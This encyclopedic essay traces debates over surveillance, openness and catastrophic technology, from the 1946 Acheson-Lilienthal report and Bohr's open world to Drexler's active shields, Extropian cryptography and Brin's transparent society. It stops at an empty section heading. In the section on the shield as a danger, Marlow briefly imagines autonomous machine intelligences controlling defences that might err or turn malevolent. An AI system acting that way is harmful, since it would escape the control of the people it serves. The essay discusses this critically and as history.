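# Surveillance, openness and existential risk from technology

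## The problem, and how it first arose with the atomic bomb

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. So far only governments with large nuclear arsenals have been able to cause anything close to that on purpose. Other technologies, especially engineered pathogens, may one day give a comparable power to a small group or even one person. Punishing the attacker afterwards would be too late to help anyone, so the authorities would have to find the attacker beforehand. Since they could not know in advance who it was, they might have to watch a great many people who had done nothing wrong. Opponents reply that a state able to watch people that closely is itself a grave danger and could destroy the open society it set out to protect.

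Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population without prior suspicion of the individuals watched, as when an agency collects the records of every telephone call in a country. Targeted monitoring covers only particular materials, equipment, services or jobs through which a dangerous capability must pass. Examples include an inspector weighing the uranium in a fuel plant and a company checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of known pathogens. Both kinds of monitoring can serve preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping an illegal act before anyone carries it out, but mass surveillance intrudes on far more people.

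"Openness" is more ambiguous, because people on every side of the argument claim to defend it. It can mean freedom from routine surveillance, the free publication of knowledge and tools, or institutions that outsiders can inspect, such as a laboratory that admits foreign visitors or a government whose files journalists can read. These kinds of openness can conflict. Suppose a team sequences a dangerous virus and publishes the genome. Vaccine makers anywhere can start work the same day, which is the usual argument for free publication. But more people can now try to build the virus, which strengthens the demand to watch laboratories and their staff, so some people may lose their privacy. If a security agency does the watching in secret, outsiders can no longer inspect the institution that matters most. A country might instead keep the genome secret and leave its laboratories alone, but it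 would then be giving up free publication to protect privacy.

### Why punishment is not enough

Society can tolerate a high rate of failure in ordinary policing. Many burglars are never caught and some murders stay unsolved, but each crime does limited harm and the prospect of punishment keeps the total down. A would-be thief who weighs the gain against the risk of punishment will often hold back, even if he would probably escape. The police therefore only need to catch enough offenders to keep the threat credible, so a free country can leave people alone until there is some reason to suspect them.

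Deterring crime through punishment works only if society can survive the crimes that still happen. If one attack can kill a large part of humanity, the police cannot learn from it and do better next time, and there may be no court left to try anyone. Deterrence also depends on offenders caring what happens to them. Someone who expects or wants to die in the attack has no reason to fear prison, however long the sentence. Punishment does little to prevent honest laboratory accidents, which could be just as deadly. Society therefore has to prevent these disasters without relying on deterrence, and with almost no failures.

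### The chance of at least one attack

How few failures are tolerable depends on how many people have the capability. Suppose that *n* people could each carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability *p*. Any one of them refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one attack in the year is

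1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in a million, the results are as follows.

| People able to attack | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1% | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 10% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | practically certain |

In this example, the near-certainty in the bottom row comes entirely from the spread of the capability, because people are no more malicious there than in the rows above.

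Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same model to estimate how long a civilization lasts. In it, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), where *E* is the number of people or governments holding the means of destruction and *P* is the chance per year that a given one of them ends civilization. Sotos showed that the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. To estimate *E*, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and found almost 180,000 people who had each written or co-written at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years.

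That is not a forecast. Publishing five papers in genetics does not make anyone able to build and release such a plague, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms at all. He had in mind a technique that nobody has yet described. He also counts people in *E* only if they control every step from making the weapon to delivering it, so he puts *E* for nuclear weapons at only about two, the American and Russian leaders, although bomb designs are comparatively well known. The figure of one in a million for *p* is a round number. Nobody has measured *p*, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

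The formula also makes three assumptions, which are not equally important. One is that attackers act independently, but real ones recruit and imitate each other. Ten people conspiring together make one attack rather than ten, and if attempts come in clusters, more years pass without any. For a given *p*, the formula therefore tends to overstate the yearly danger.

The model gives everyone the same *p*, which is false but causes little error when the individual probabilities are tiny, because then only their sum matters much. A population of harmless people with a few dangerous ones gives about the same result as a uniform population with the same average. But one determined person can raise the sum a great deal. With 2,755 possible attackers at one in a million each a year, the median survival time is 251 years. If one of them has a 15% chance a year instead, it falls to 4.2 years, according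 to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. If the danger is concentrated like this, finding the few dangerous people would achieve nearly everything that watching everyone could, provided there were some way to tell who they are.

Finally, the formula assumes that every attempt succeeds, which probably exaggerates the risk more than any of its other assumptions. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the yearly risk from 10 million capable people would be about 10% rather than a near-certainty. That is still intolerable for a catastrophe of this size, but at that level defences such as vaccines could make a difference.

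The same arithmetic shows how effective surveillance would have to be. If ten million capable people each have a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, there will be ten attempts a year on average. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, the authorities would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and a risk of 1% a year still adds up to about 63% over a century. With only 10,000 capable people, the yearly risk would be 1% without any surveillance. Keeping the number of capable people small can therefore reduce the risk as much as a very good surveillance system, without the false alarms about innocent people that any such system would raise. Sotos left it open whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring *P* to zero. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the best-known later statement of the worry, is that continued technological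 development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

### Screwdrivers and inspectors

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, expected them to spread. The Nation's *Bin Laden's Nuclear Connection* quotes him as thinking in 1945 that they would be "very cheap if anyone wants to make them". At a closed Senate hearing the next year, a senator asked him whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of a bomb into New York and blow up the city. Oppenheimer said that of course they could. Asked what instrument would detect a bomb hidden somewhere in the city, he answered, "A screwdriver." The South China Morning Post's *American Prometheus*, a review of Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, prints the exchange with an editor's note in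 brackets that the screwdriver was for opening each and every crate and suitcase, which is almost certainly what he meant. If no instrument can identify the crate that holds the bomb, searchers have to open everyone's crates to find it.

The American government did look for a better instrument. A secret study known as Screwdriver led in 1952 to Project Doorstop, which used a few hidden radiation detectors, mainly at airports in New York and San Antonio. Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb* describes it as the first security screening of air passengers anywhere. In one respect the detectors were a great improvement on the screwdriver, since they could detect one kind of material without revealing what else was in a suitcase. But travellers did not know about them, and no details reached the public until 2010, after a freedom-of-information request to the FBI. The project was kept secret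 because a smuggler who knew of the detectors could have used another airport, but this also meant that for more than half a century no outsider could ask whether the scheme worked.

Major General Leslie Groves, who had supervised the development of the bomb, told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that inspectors would have to be able to go "into every man's house" and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world", as Time's *The Atomic Age* reported.

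A board of five consultants to the State Department reached a quite different view in March 1946. They had started out trying to make inspection work, but they agreed unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" if nations merely promised not to build bombs and inspectors were the only check on the promise. The chairman was David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, and the other members were Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who led the committee that appointed the board.

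Part of their case was technical. Much of the work that leads to a bomb also leads to a power station, so an inspector would often have to judge what a plant was for as well as what it did. Every stage on every path from raw material to weapon would need some control, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, since they could not search sensibly for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. An agency that policed but did no research would soon fall behind.

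The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to guard against diversion at one diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and check where scientists, many technologists and probably students lived and worked. Inspecting factories would therefore have led to surveillance of a profession by foreigners with special privileges, which the consultants thought Americans would find about as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good people would take the job, because the motive it offered was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

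They thought rivalry between nations was the main difficulty. Each question an inspector asked would imply that the host country was cheating. Worse, a government that suspected its neighbour of a secret programme would have a strong reason to start its own, so a ban that relied on inspection alone would encourage the violations it was supposed to detect.

### Ownership in place of policing

The consultants called inspection a vital part of any system, but they wanted to reduce what it had to cover. They proposed an international agency that would own and run the dangerous activities, such as uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium, and leave the rest to nations and private firms. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as transcribed by Atomic Archive, illustrates the advantage with uranium mining. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful ends, inspectors must find out what each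 mine is really for. But if only the agency may mine it, the opening of any other mine is a "red light" whatever its purpose, and other countries are warned while they still have time to act.

This is targeted monitoring in nearly its purest form. It depended on a fact of physics: as far as anyone knew, a bomb could not be made without uranium, which occurs in rich deposits in relatively few places. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could be had from clay or iron. Acheson's committee praised the plan, in the letter that passed the report on, for leaving as much freedom as possible to ordinary research. Groves was one of those who signed the letter, and the plan did not require anyone to enter every man's house.

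The consultants did not expect fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a fusion device in 1952. Their point about uranium still held, because hydrogen bombs need a fission bomb to set them off. They were more careful about the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which were hard to hide because they were enormous. They warned that this size was "not a law of nature". A bottleneck that makes targeted monitoring possible can widen as techniques improve. Pathogens are harder to monitor from the start because growing them doesn't require a rare ore.

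The plan also required the United States to disclose secrets, because an international agency could not control what it did not understand. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort to build the bomb by as much as a year. But it seriously doubted that any country, leaving aside Britain and Canada, could carry out so intensive a programme, and it thought the disclosures would not appreciably shorten a slower one. The consultants held that the American monopoly would inevitably disappear and that their plan would only hasten its end.

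Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added a demand that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. It wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, whereas the consultants had left open how long the United States might go on making them. It eventually used its veto in the Security Council. The General Assembly approved the control scheme at its third session, as the title of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *International control of atomic energy and the prohibition of atomic weapons* (1949) records, but it could not compel any country to join. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

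The failure of the Baruch Plan is little evidence about whether inspection works, since the negotiations failed before anything was inspected. Later history is somewhat better evidence. Since the early 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has sent inspectors into plants owned by individual states, which is close to the arrangement the consultants thought hopeless. Several more governments have built bombs since then, some without ever accepting full inspection, but no private group is known to have built one. The judgment that there was "no prospect of security" therefore looks too strong, although the difficulty and expense of enriching uranium probably did more than inspectors to stop private groups from building bombs.

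### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the British and American bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He thought openness between states could itself provide security. A working paper from the Wilson Center connects Oppenheimer's part in the Acheson-Lilienthal report with his adoption of Bohr's ideas. Bohr set out these ideas publicly in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), after the atomic negotiations had failed.

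Bohr argued that governments race for a weapon because they fear that others are preparing it in secret. He thought that promises would not remove this fear, but that knowing what others were doing might. In a memorandum of March 1945, which the letter reproduces, he called for universal access to scientific discoveries and for every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, to be open to international control. He expected such control to be fairly easy, because making the explosive took such unusual industrial efforts. The consultants of 1946 feared that rivalry would wreck any system of inspection, but Bohr hoped that enough mutual openness would reduce the rivalry.

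The obvious difficulty is that states will open their arsenals only to those they already trust. Bohr replied that one side should go first. In 1948 he urged the American government to offer full openness on a mutual basis, and argued that the offer would do good even if others rejected it, since a state that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. The American government did not take this up, so the claim went untested at the time, but events in the 1980s partly tested it. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), held for the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov with initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny, and argues that they helped to end the nuclear arms race. This supports Bohr on the value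 of going first. But Velikhov was an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted to end the race, and it is much less clear what an offer of openness would have achieved with Stalin.

Bohr wanted this openness for states and large enterprises, but not for private life. In a 1964 article quoted by johnw on Substack, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr was absolute about the need for "a very open world" but also thought people need privacy to make mistakes and correct them. Only what might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world. This line was fairly easy to draw for atomic bombs, because the threat lay in mines, reactors and separation plants. Bohr noticed a harder case in medical science, which he wrote had also "created means of extinguishing life on a terrifying scale". He suggested no remedy for this beyond universal confidence and responsibility. Someone can grow bacteria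 in a spare room, and an inspector would have to intrude on the private life that Bohr wanted to leave alone to find them.

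## Active shields and mutual transparency, 1986 to 1999

In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom. He thought people would one day build something from scratch that was more dangerous than the bacteria evolution has produced. His central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that could make almost anything from common materials, including copies of itself. Nobody has built one, so his proposals for controlling assemblers concern a hypothetical machine. But he was among the first to ask in detail what a free society could do if one hidden workshop could end life on Earth.

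Many of Drexler's early readers were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They wanted assemblers for the medicine and wealth they might bring, so a ban did not appeal to them. Most of those who wrote about politics also distrusted governments too much to want a world police. Drexler proposed to leave defence to automatic machines. Twelve years later the physicist and novelist David Brin, whom many transhumanists read, proposed to let everybody watch everybody, including the police.

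### One speck of ordinary matter

Replicators, machines that copy themselves, are dangerous because their numbers can double repeatedly. In Drexler's example, each replicator takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, so after ten hours and 36 doublings, one machine becomes 2^36, or more than 68 billion. He calculated that within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth if their raw materials lasted, which they would not. Replicators in the open would also have to find energy, shed heat and travel. Even so, Drexler thought that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

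A government needs heavy equipment and rare isotopes to devastate the Earth with nuclear bombs, but a single speck of ordinary elements could start such devastation. The consultants of 1946 had warned of a similar case, in which inspectors would have no rare ore to track.

Writers had worried about runaway self-copying machines since the 1910s, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones. He thought laboratory accidents would be fairly easy to prevent. Engineers could fit a replicator with a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, and leave out any capacity to evolve. He worried much more about theft and misuse, because designers would then face intelligent opponents. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler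 argued that factories would not need free-living replicators, so a runaway one would almost certainly have been built deliberately. If they are right, avoiding such replicators would remove most of the risk of accidents but not the risk of an attack by one person.

### Why Drexler expected a ban to fail

Drexler considered several ways of stopping the research. He argued that if individual scientists held back, others would carry on, and that if one country banned the work, another, quite possibly a more repressive one, would take the lead. He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising but saw two obstacles. First, biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with its own medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line. Second, replicators are microscopic, so they would be harder for inspectors to find than reactors.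 He questioned whether anyone could be sure that some hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough.

The remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, suppress its own research as well as theirs, and then keep the whole world under permanent surveillance. Drexler concluded that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent development indefinitely, and that in the hands of anything like a modern government such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy nevertheless called for giving up such research.

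Drexler wanted activists to press for selective delay, so that society would be prepared for threats before they arrived. Later writers call this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Drexler's point about the missing line is the strongest part of this case, and it applies to biology at least as well as to nanotechnology. His argument about the basement hacker is weaker, because forty years without an assembler suggest that building the first one would take large teams and a great deal of equipment, which inspectors can find. He also assumed that the Soviet Union would be the rival to benefit from any Western restraint, but it dissolved five years after the book appeared.

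### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler called whoever would build the first assemblers the "leading force", and assumed for the sake of argument that democracies would control it. Its first task would be to share the benefits of assemblers without giving others unrestricted ones. It could hand out limited assemblers, which would make only the products their makers had programmed, such as houses, computers or toothbrushes, and could not copy themselves freely. People who already had cheap goods would have less reason to develop an unrestricted assembler of their own.

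Scientists and engineers would still need to experiment, so Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb that plugs into a home computer. Its working space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Around this space are layers of sensors, a small incendiary charge and a thick diamond shell. If anyone punctures the outer layer, the charge burns everything inside at a temperature that no material survives. The laboratory lets out information but no matter, so hobbyists and even children could safely build voracious replicators without anyone watching them.

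A user could also perfect a lethal replicator in there and keep the design. Drexler relied on the design being useless without an unrestricted assembler outside, and he wanted a public safety review before limited assemblers made anything new. The scheme depends on controlling one thing, unrestricted assemblers, much as the 1946 plan depended on controlling uranium. To maintain that control, he suggested that the leading force destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers. He was willing to give up free publication of one method so that people could otherwise invent freely and without surveillance. He admitted that this would only delay the method's spread, because somebody would eventually rediscover it.

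Drexler wanted the time used to build active shields, his term for automatic defences that detect and destroy dangerous replicators, somewhat as white blood cells deal with germs. Engineers would develop the shields by playing both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories, then test the best ones in Earth-like surroundings in space.

A shield would have to detect unauthorized replication early, wherever it began. In Drexler's doubling example the machines multiply a thousandfold in under three hours, so even a short delay would make the task much harder. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes replicators that first spread thinly through living matter and only then begin to destroy it, which leaves no advancing front to detect. A shield would have to recognize them at very low concentrations, while leaving alone the bacteria in the same soil and the legitimate machines of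 a society full of nanotechnology. It could fail by missing an attack or by destroying things people depend on. Drexler said very little about how a shield would tell dangerous replicators from harmless bacteria and machines, and conceded that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately.

His grounds for optimism were more general. Cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria and societies against criminals, and in each case the defender fights on home ground with more resources. Automated engineering might also be a million times faster than human engineering, in which case a one-year lead would equal a million years of human design work.

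Drexler's comparison with biology proves less than he wanted. Immune systems have kept species going, but the Black Death still killed about a third of Europe's people. Drexler acknowledged that such failures have been common, and an active shield could not be allowed to fail even once. He also admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, so there would be a period of danger before any shield was ready. He expected the leading force to use a temporary but overwhelming military advantage to stop opponents from catching up, so the shield would face only attackers who gathered their resources in secret. The shield would therefore have the best chance of working in a world that one power already dominated.

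### Who would control the shield

Drexler knew that a machine able to destroy replicators everywhere might also serve a conqueror, so he wanted shields that could sense, assess and act without taking orders. His example was an orbital missile defence that would fire only when it detected a massive flight of missiles, and could not tell whose they were. No general could use it to blockade space or attack a rival's satellites. It would make space dangerous for any attacker's missiles to cross, as seas and mountain ranges once were for armies.

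The system's builders could let other countries inspect the key designs, components and production steps to convince them that it would do only this. Drexler thought that inspections need not give away the technology, since people can know what a machine does without knowing how to make it. He wanted institutions with checks and balances to run the project, with their purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. He relied on redundancy within the machines and on differently designed parts that could correct one another's mistakes.

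The problem is harder than the missile example suggests. A thousand rockets leaving their silos are unmistakable, so the builders could fix a narrow rule in advance and never change it. A shield against replicators would have to cope with whatever an intelligent enemy invented next, so somebody would have to keep revising its rules. Those people would hold much the kind of power that the fixed rule was meant to deny to everyone. Outsiders who inspected the shield before launch would also learn little about an update sent years later to machines too small to see.

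Drexler feared such power at least as much as he feared replicators. Part of his chapter on destruction describes what states could do with the new machines, and surveillance is among the first examples. A government could fill the environment with tiny sensors and use artificial intelligence that understands speech to listen to everyone without, as Drexler put it, employing half the population as listeners. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers for some 16 million people, and even they could not listen to every conversation. Drexler saw that machines would remove this limit, because listening to more people would no longer require hiring more listeners.

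They would also remove a limit on rulers, who have always needed subjects to work and fight for them, and so have had to keep most of them alive and fairly willing. Drexler warned that totalitarian states which needed neither workers nor soldiers might "well discard most of the population". He had already noted that a state could use cell-repair technology to tranquillize or alter people cheaply. By this reasoning, a tyranny could be more thorough and more durable than any before it.

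This makes the shield awkward for him, because it needs small detectors nearly everywhere, which is also the first thing the tyrant needs. The shield and the tyrant's surveillance differ in what the devices sense and where they send the information. A detector that responds only to unauthorized replication does not need a microphone, but citizens would have no practical way to check billions of tiny devices for one. They would have to rely on the inspectors of the factory that made the detectors.

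### The shield as a danger in itself

Some critics thought the shield might be the greater danger even if nobody misused it. Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, an appendix to his thriller *Nano*, called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He saw them as weapons of mass destruction controlled by non-human intelligences, which might make a mistake or turn malevolent. He quoted a definition from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. It requires constraints that limit or prevent a shield's offensive use, but Marlow doubted that people could rely on the intelligence in control and thought it might have to be infallible. Drexler had not required infallibility, since he expected individual parts to fail and hoped the others would catch the failures.

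Marlow's alternative shows how hard the problem is. He proposed a "superswarm" of simpler machines spread over the surface of the Earth, through the oceans and deep underground, so that no time would be lost travelling to an outbreak. Each machine would constantly transmit a signal that all was well. If the signal weakened or was jammed in some area, the neighbouring machines would attack from every side. The swarm would have no central command for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts would destroy any that went wrong.

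The swarm would have neither a ruler nor an off switch. Its ability to attack itself would help with a local fault but not with a flaw in the program that every machine shared. Marlow conceded that if the swarm went wrong on a large scale, the end would come everywhere at once. He called it clearly insane to carry out a plan with such a drawback and probably more insane not to, but he did not recommend building the swarm. He also wanted covert scouts to roam the planet looking for anomalies, which is very close to the sensor-filled environment that Drexler feared. Later versions of active shields try to avoid such a single system by dividing the defence among many parties.

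### The Extropians and strong cryptography

In the 1990s, the Extropians, a transhumanist group mostly in California, took such questions more seriously than anyone else. Their leader, the philosopher Max More, set out their creed in *The Extropian Principles*. Early versions included "spontaneous order", the idea that markets and other undirected processes produce better results than planners. In version 3.0 (1998), More replaced this principle with "open society". He committed Extropians to freedom of speech, action and experimentation, and opposed authoritarian social control, preferring the rule of law and the dispersal of power.

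The openness More valued was mainly free publication, free criticism and institutions that people can challenge. He valued it partly as a means of progress, because a society finds its mistakes by letting people try things and letting others object. That is a good reason to distrust a planetary police force, which would have few critics able to correct it. But free experimentation works badly when a single mistake with a replicator could be irreversible, and More gave no rule for telling in advance which experiments were that dangerous.

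Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist who wrote on the Extropians mailing list and co-founded another list called Cypherpunks, cared most about freedom from surveillance. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) he predicted that strong encryption would let any two people talk and trade without revealing their names, even to each other, and that governments would then be unable to tax or regulate much of what people did. He wrote that officials would object on grounds of national security, drug dealing and tax evasion, and that many of these objections would be valid. He also wrote that anonymous markets would make even extortion and murder for hire possible. He expected encryption to spread anyway and welcomed the result.

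May's prediction has held up well. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the government would have held spare keys. The proposal failed within a few years, and ordinary telephones now encrypt messages by default. His defence of encryption, however, is complete only for crimes that a society can survive. Everything on his list does limited damage, so he could reasonably weigh the harm against the gain in liberty, but the balance changes if someone can use encryption to buy help with a plague. Still, encryption hides only what people tell each other, not a fermenter or a shipment of uranium, so a society could allow perfectly private conversation and still monitor the few materials that matter. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of what is needed to make a weapon is information.

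When members of the Extropians list discussed shields directly, they tended to think of protecting themselves rather than the planet. In August 1999, Meyering (1999) asked in *Active Shield Concepts* what Drexler meant by "active shield", and what would stop an enemy from freezing a nanomachine and scanning it atom by atom to learn its design. Bradbury (1999) replied the next day, admitting that he had not read Drexler's book for a while. He compared a shield to a car's airbag, or to a fabric that stiffens when something sharp strikes it, and imagined a swarm of tiny robots flying close to its owner's body. He suggested that the machines might protect a secret design by taking themselves apart when they detected an intruder, but he expected most designs to be open source anyway.

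A personal swarm raises fewer political worries than a global one but protects less. It might save its owner from an attack while the forests and crops are eaten. The exchange about secrecy also applies to global shields. Publishing a shield's design would let attackers rehearse against it, but keeping the design secret would leave the public with only the builders' word that the shield does not listen to them. Drexler tried to reconcile secrecy with public scrutiny by distinguishing between knowing what a machine does and knowing how to make it. However, disclosing what a shield does would reveal what it looks for, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

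In another thread, a member complained that nobody had proposed an active shield that would withstand nuclear weapons. Forrest Bishop replied that sheer bulk was one defence, since all the nuclear weapons in the world would barely dent Mount Everest. Bulk might protect people sheltering deep underground, but his reply implies that a shield made of small, delicate machines could be destroyed by an older and cruder weapon.

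### Brin's two cities

May wanted to stop the watchers from seeing. Brin thought this would fail, and in *The Transparent Society* (1998) he argued for making the watchers visible too. The book won the American Library Association's Freedom of Speech Award, according to Foresight Institute's page *Defend Against Physical Threats*. The page is for a recorded session on a later, "multipolar" version of active shields, at which Brin spoke.

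He began with two imaginary cities a couple of decades in the future. Both have cameras on every lamp post and very little street crime. In the first, the pictures go to police headquarters, while in the second, any citizen can look through any camera, though homes remain private. A woman walking home at night can check whether somebody is waiting round the corner, and an officer making an arrest has to assume that strangers are watching. Police headquarters has cameras too, including in the room where officers use the system, so citizens can see what the officers choose to look at.

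The argument for the second city begins with the prediction that cameras will keep getting smaller, cheaper and better. A law against them will restrain ordinary people, but governments, corporations and criminals will evade it, and small cameras are hard to find. Banning cameras therefore cannot prevent the first city, and the remaining choice is who may look through them. If only the authorities may, they will eventually abuse the privilege, as every powerful group in history has done when nobody could criticize it. If everyone may, the authorities can still catch criminals, and citizens can also detect abuses by the authorities.

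Brin called this reciprocal accountability, and he thought freedom had usually come from it. Science, markets, courts and elections all work, in his view, because rivals can find each other's errors. He noticed that people generally want privacy for themselves and accountability for everybody else, and he proposed that they accept some accountability in return for imposing it on the powerful. He was therefore sceptical of May's remedy. Encryption might help, but the rich and powerful would make the best use of secrecy, and a tiny camera over a keyboard could record a password before the computer encrypted anything.

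Brin thought that people would keep a good deal of privacy under mutual transparency, because snooping is itself visible. Diners in a restaurant can easily see the other tables, but few stare, because the people they stared at would notice. A peeping Tom would likewise be more careful if he knew that his victims could find out who had been looking. This argument works for people who have to face one another. It is less convincing for strangers on the other side of the world, or for someone with an unpopular religion whose neighbours disapprove openly and without shame. Scrutiny by a whole town may make a person unfree even if no official is watching.

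Cameras have spread as predicted, but the pictures have not become equally available to everyone. Police body cameras, for example, came into wide use in the United States after 2014, but in many places the police department largely decides whether and when the public sees a recording. Cheap cameras alone have produced something between Brin's two cities, and citizens would have to win the right to look by political means.

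### Looking back at the powerful

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, argued that equal access would not be enough even if citizens won it. His *Wired* essay *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) describes a police officer who stops somebody and demands identification. With the name, the officer can search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. The citizen can ask for the officer's name in return but gains almost nothing by it. Both have disclosed their names, but the officer already had the power to use the information. Similarly, a patient asked to undress gains nothing by telling the doctor to go first. Schneier compared existing power to an exponent that determines how much a new piece of information is worth to its holder.

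Schneier argued that forcing a government to be open narrows the gap in power between it and its citizens, while forcing citizens to be open widens it. He therefore recommended forcing only the government to be open.

Brin replied in *Wired* a few days later. He denied ever imagining that transparency would make everyone equally strong. He wanted citizens to be able to hold the strong to account, which they do together through newspapers, courts, elections and pressure groups, rather than one at a time at the roadside. He also asked how Schneier proposed to stop the powerful from watching. He thought no elite had ever let others do that, though ordinary people had sometimes managed to expose an elite.

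The best-known case from the 1990s partly supports both Brin and Schneier. In March 1991 a Los Angeles resident, George Holliday, filmed police officers beating a motorist named Rodney King. Without the film, the beating would probably have had no consequences for the officers. Even with it, a state jury acquitted them of almost everything, and two of them went to prison only after deadly riots and a second, federal trial. The film mattered because the federal government was willing to prosecute, and the film did not create that willingness. Schneier seems right that looking is of little use without the power to act, but Brin also seems right that citizens would have much less power if they could not look. They differ most on whether law can keep surveillance of citizens within limits. Brin assumed almost from the start that it could not, but he never showed this for large, permanent systems,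 which are much harder to hide from a court or a legislature than a single tiny camera.

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who had worn cameras and computers for years, put watching the watchers into practice. He called it "sousveillance", from the French for watching from below. In *Sousveillance* (2003), Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described taking wearable cameras into places that filmed their customers and recording what happened. When the devices were visible, staff and guards often objected or tried to intervene, though their employers were filming everyone in the room. The demonstrations were closer to performances than to controlled experiments, but they suggest that people in charge of cameras seldom accept being filmed themselves. The method was also limited because the customers met the guards and hardly ever the managers who had ordered the surveillance.

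### Would it stop a lone attacker?

The arguments for mutual transparency are mostly about officials. Exposure deters officials because they have posts to lose, act in the public's name, and generally want to go on living in the same society afterwards. Neither exposure nor the threat of prison would deter a suicidal attacker. To stop one, the cameras would have to reveal him before he acted, and somebody would have to be watching.

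Brin's second city has no cameras in homes, so nobody would see a pathogen being grown in a spare room. Indoor cameras would catch more, but they would abolish the private life that Brin meant to preserve. Millions of amateur watchers would notice more than a few thousand officials, but they would also report many more harmless neighbours with odd hobbies. If many people were capable of such an attack, volunteers would have to catch nearly every attempt, and nothing in Brin's case suggests that they would. An open system also helps attackers, because they can see where the police are looking, as any citizen can.

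In the book, Brin asked readers to imagine that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had brought down both towers. He expected that a frightened public would then give the authorities much wider powers. He was willing to let officials see more, provided that citizens could supervise how they used what they saw. On that reading, mutual transparency is a condition for allowing preventive policing, not a replacement for it, and the police would still have to find the attacker.

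Watching by ordinary people has sometimes helped. In July 1994, residents near a compound of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, complained about foul fumes. The police did not act on this in time, and eight months later the cult's members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Public scrutiny of the police might have made a difference, because it could have forced them to explain the delay. But the neighbours could smell the fumes because Aum was an organization with buildings and a chemical plant.

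Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, worked alone in a cabin in Montana. He posted or planted bombs for 17 years, killing three people. Neither surveillance nor a long FBI investigation had identified him when the *Washington Post* published his manifesto in September 1995. His brother recognized the ideas and the phrasing, and agents arrested him the following April. Publishing the manifesto worked only because his bombs were small enough that the police, the newspapers and his brother had years to find him.

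## Giving up technologies, restricting knowledge or watching people, 2000 to 2012

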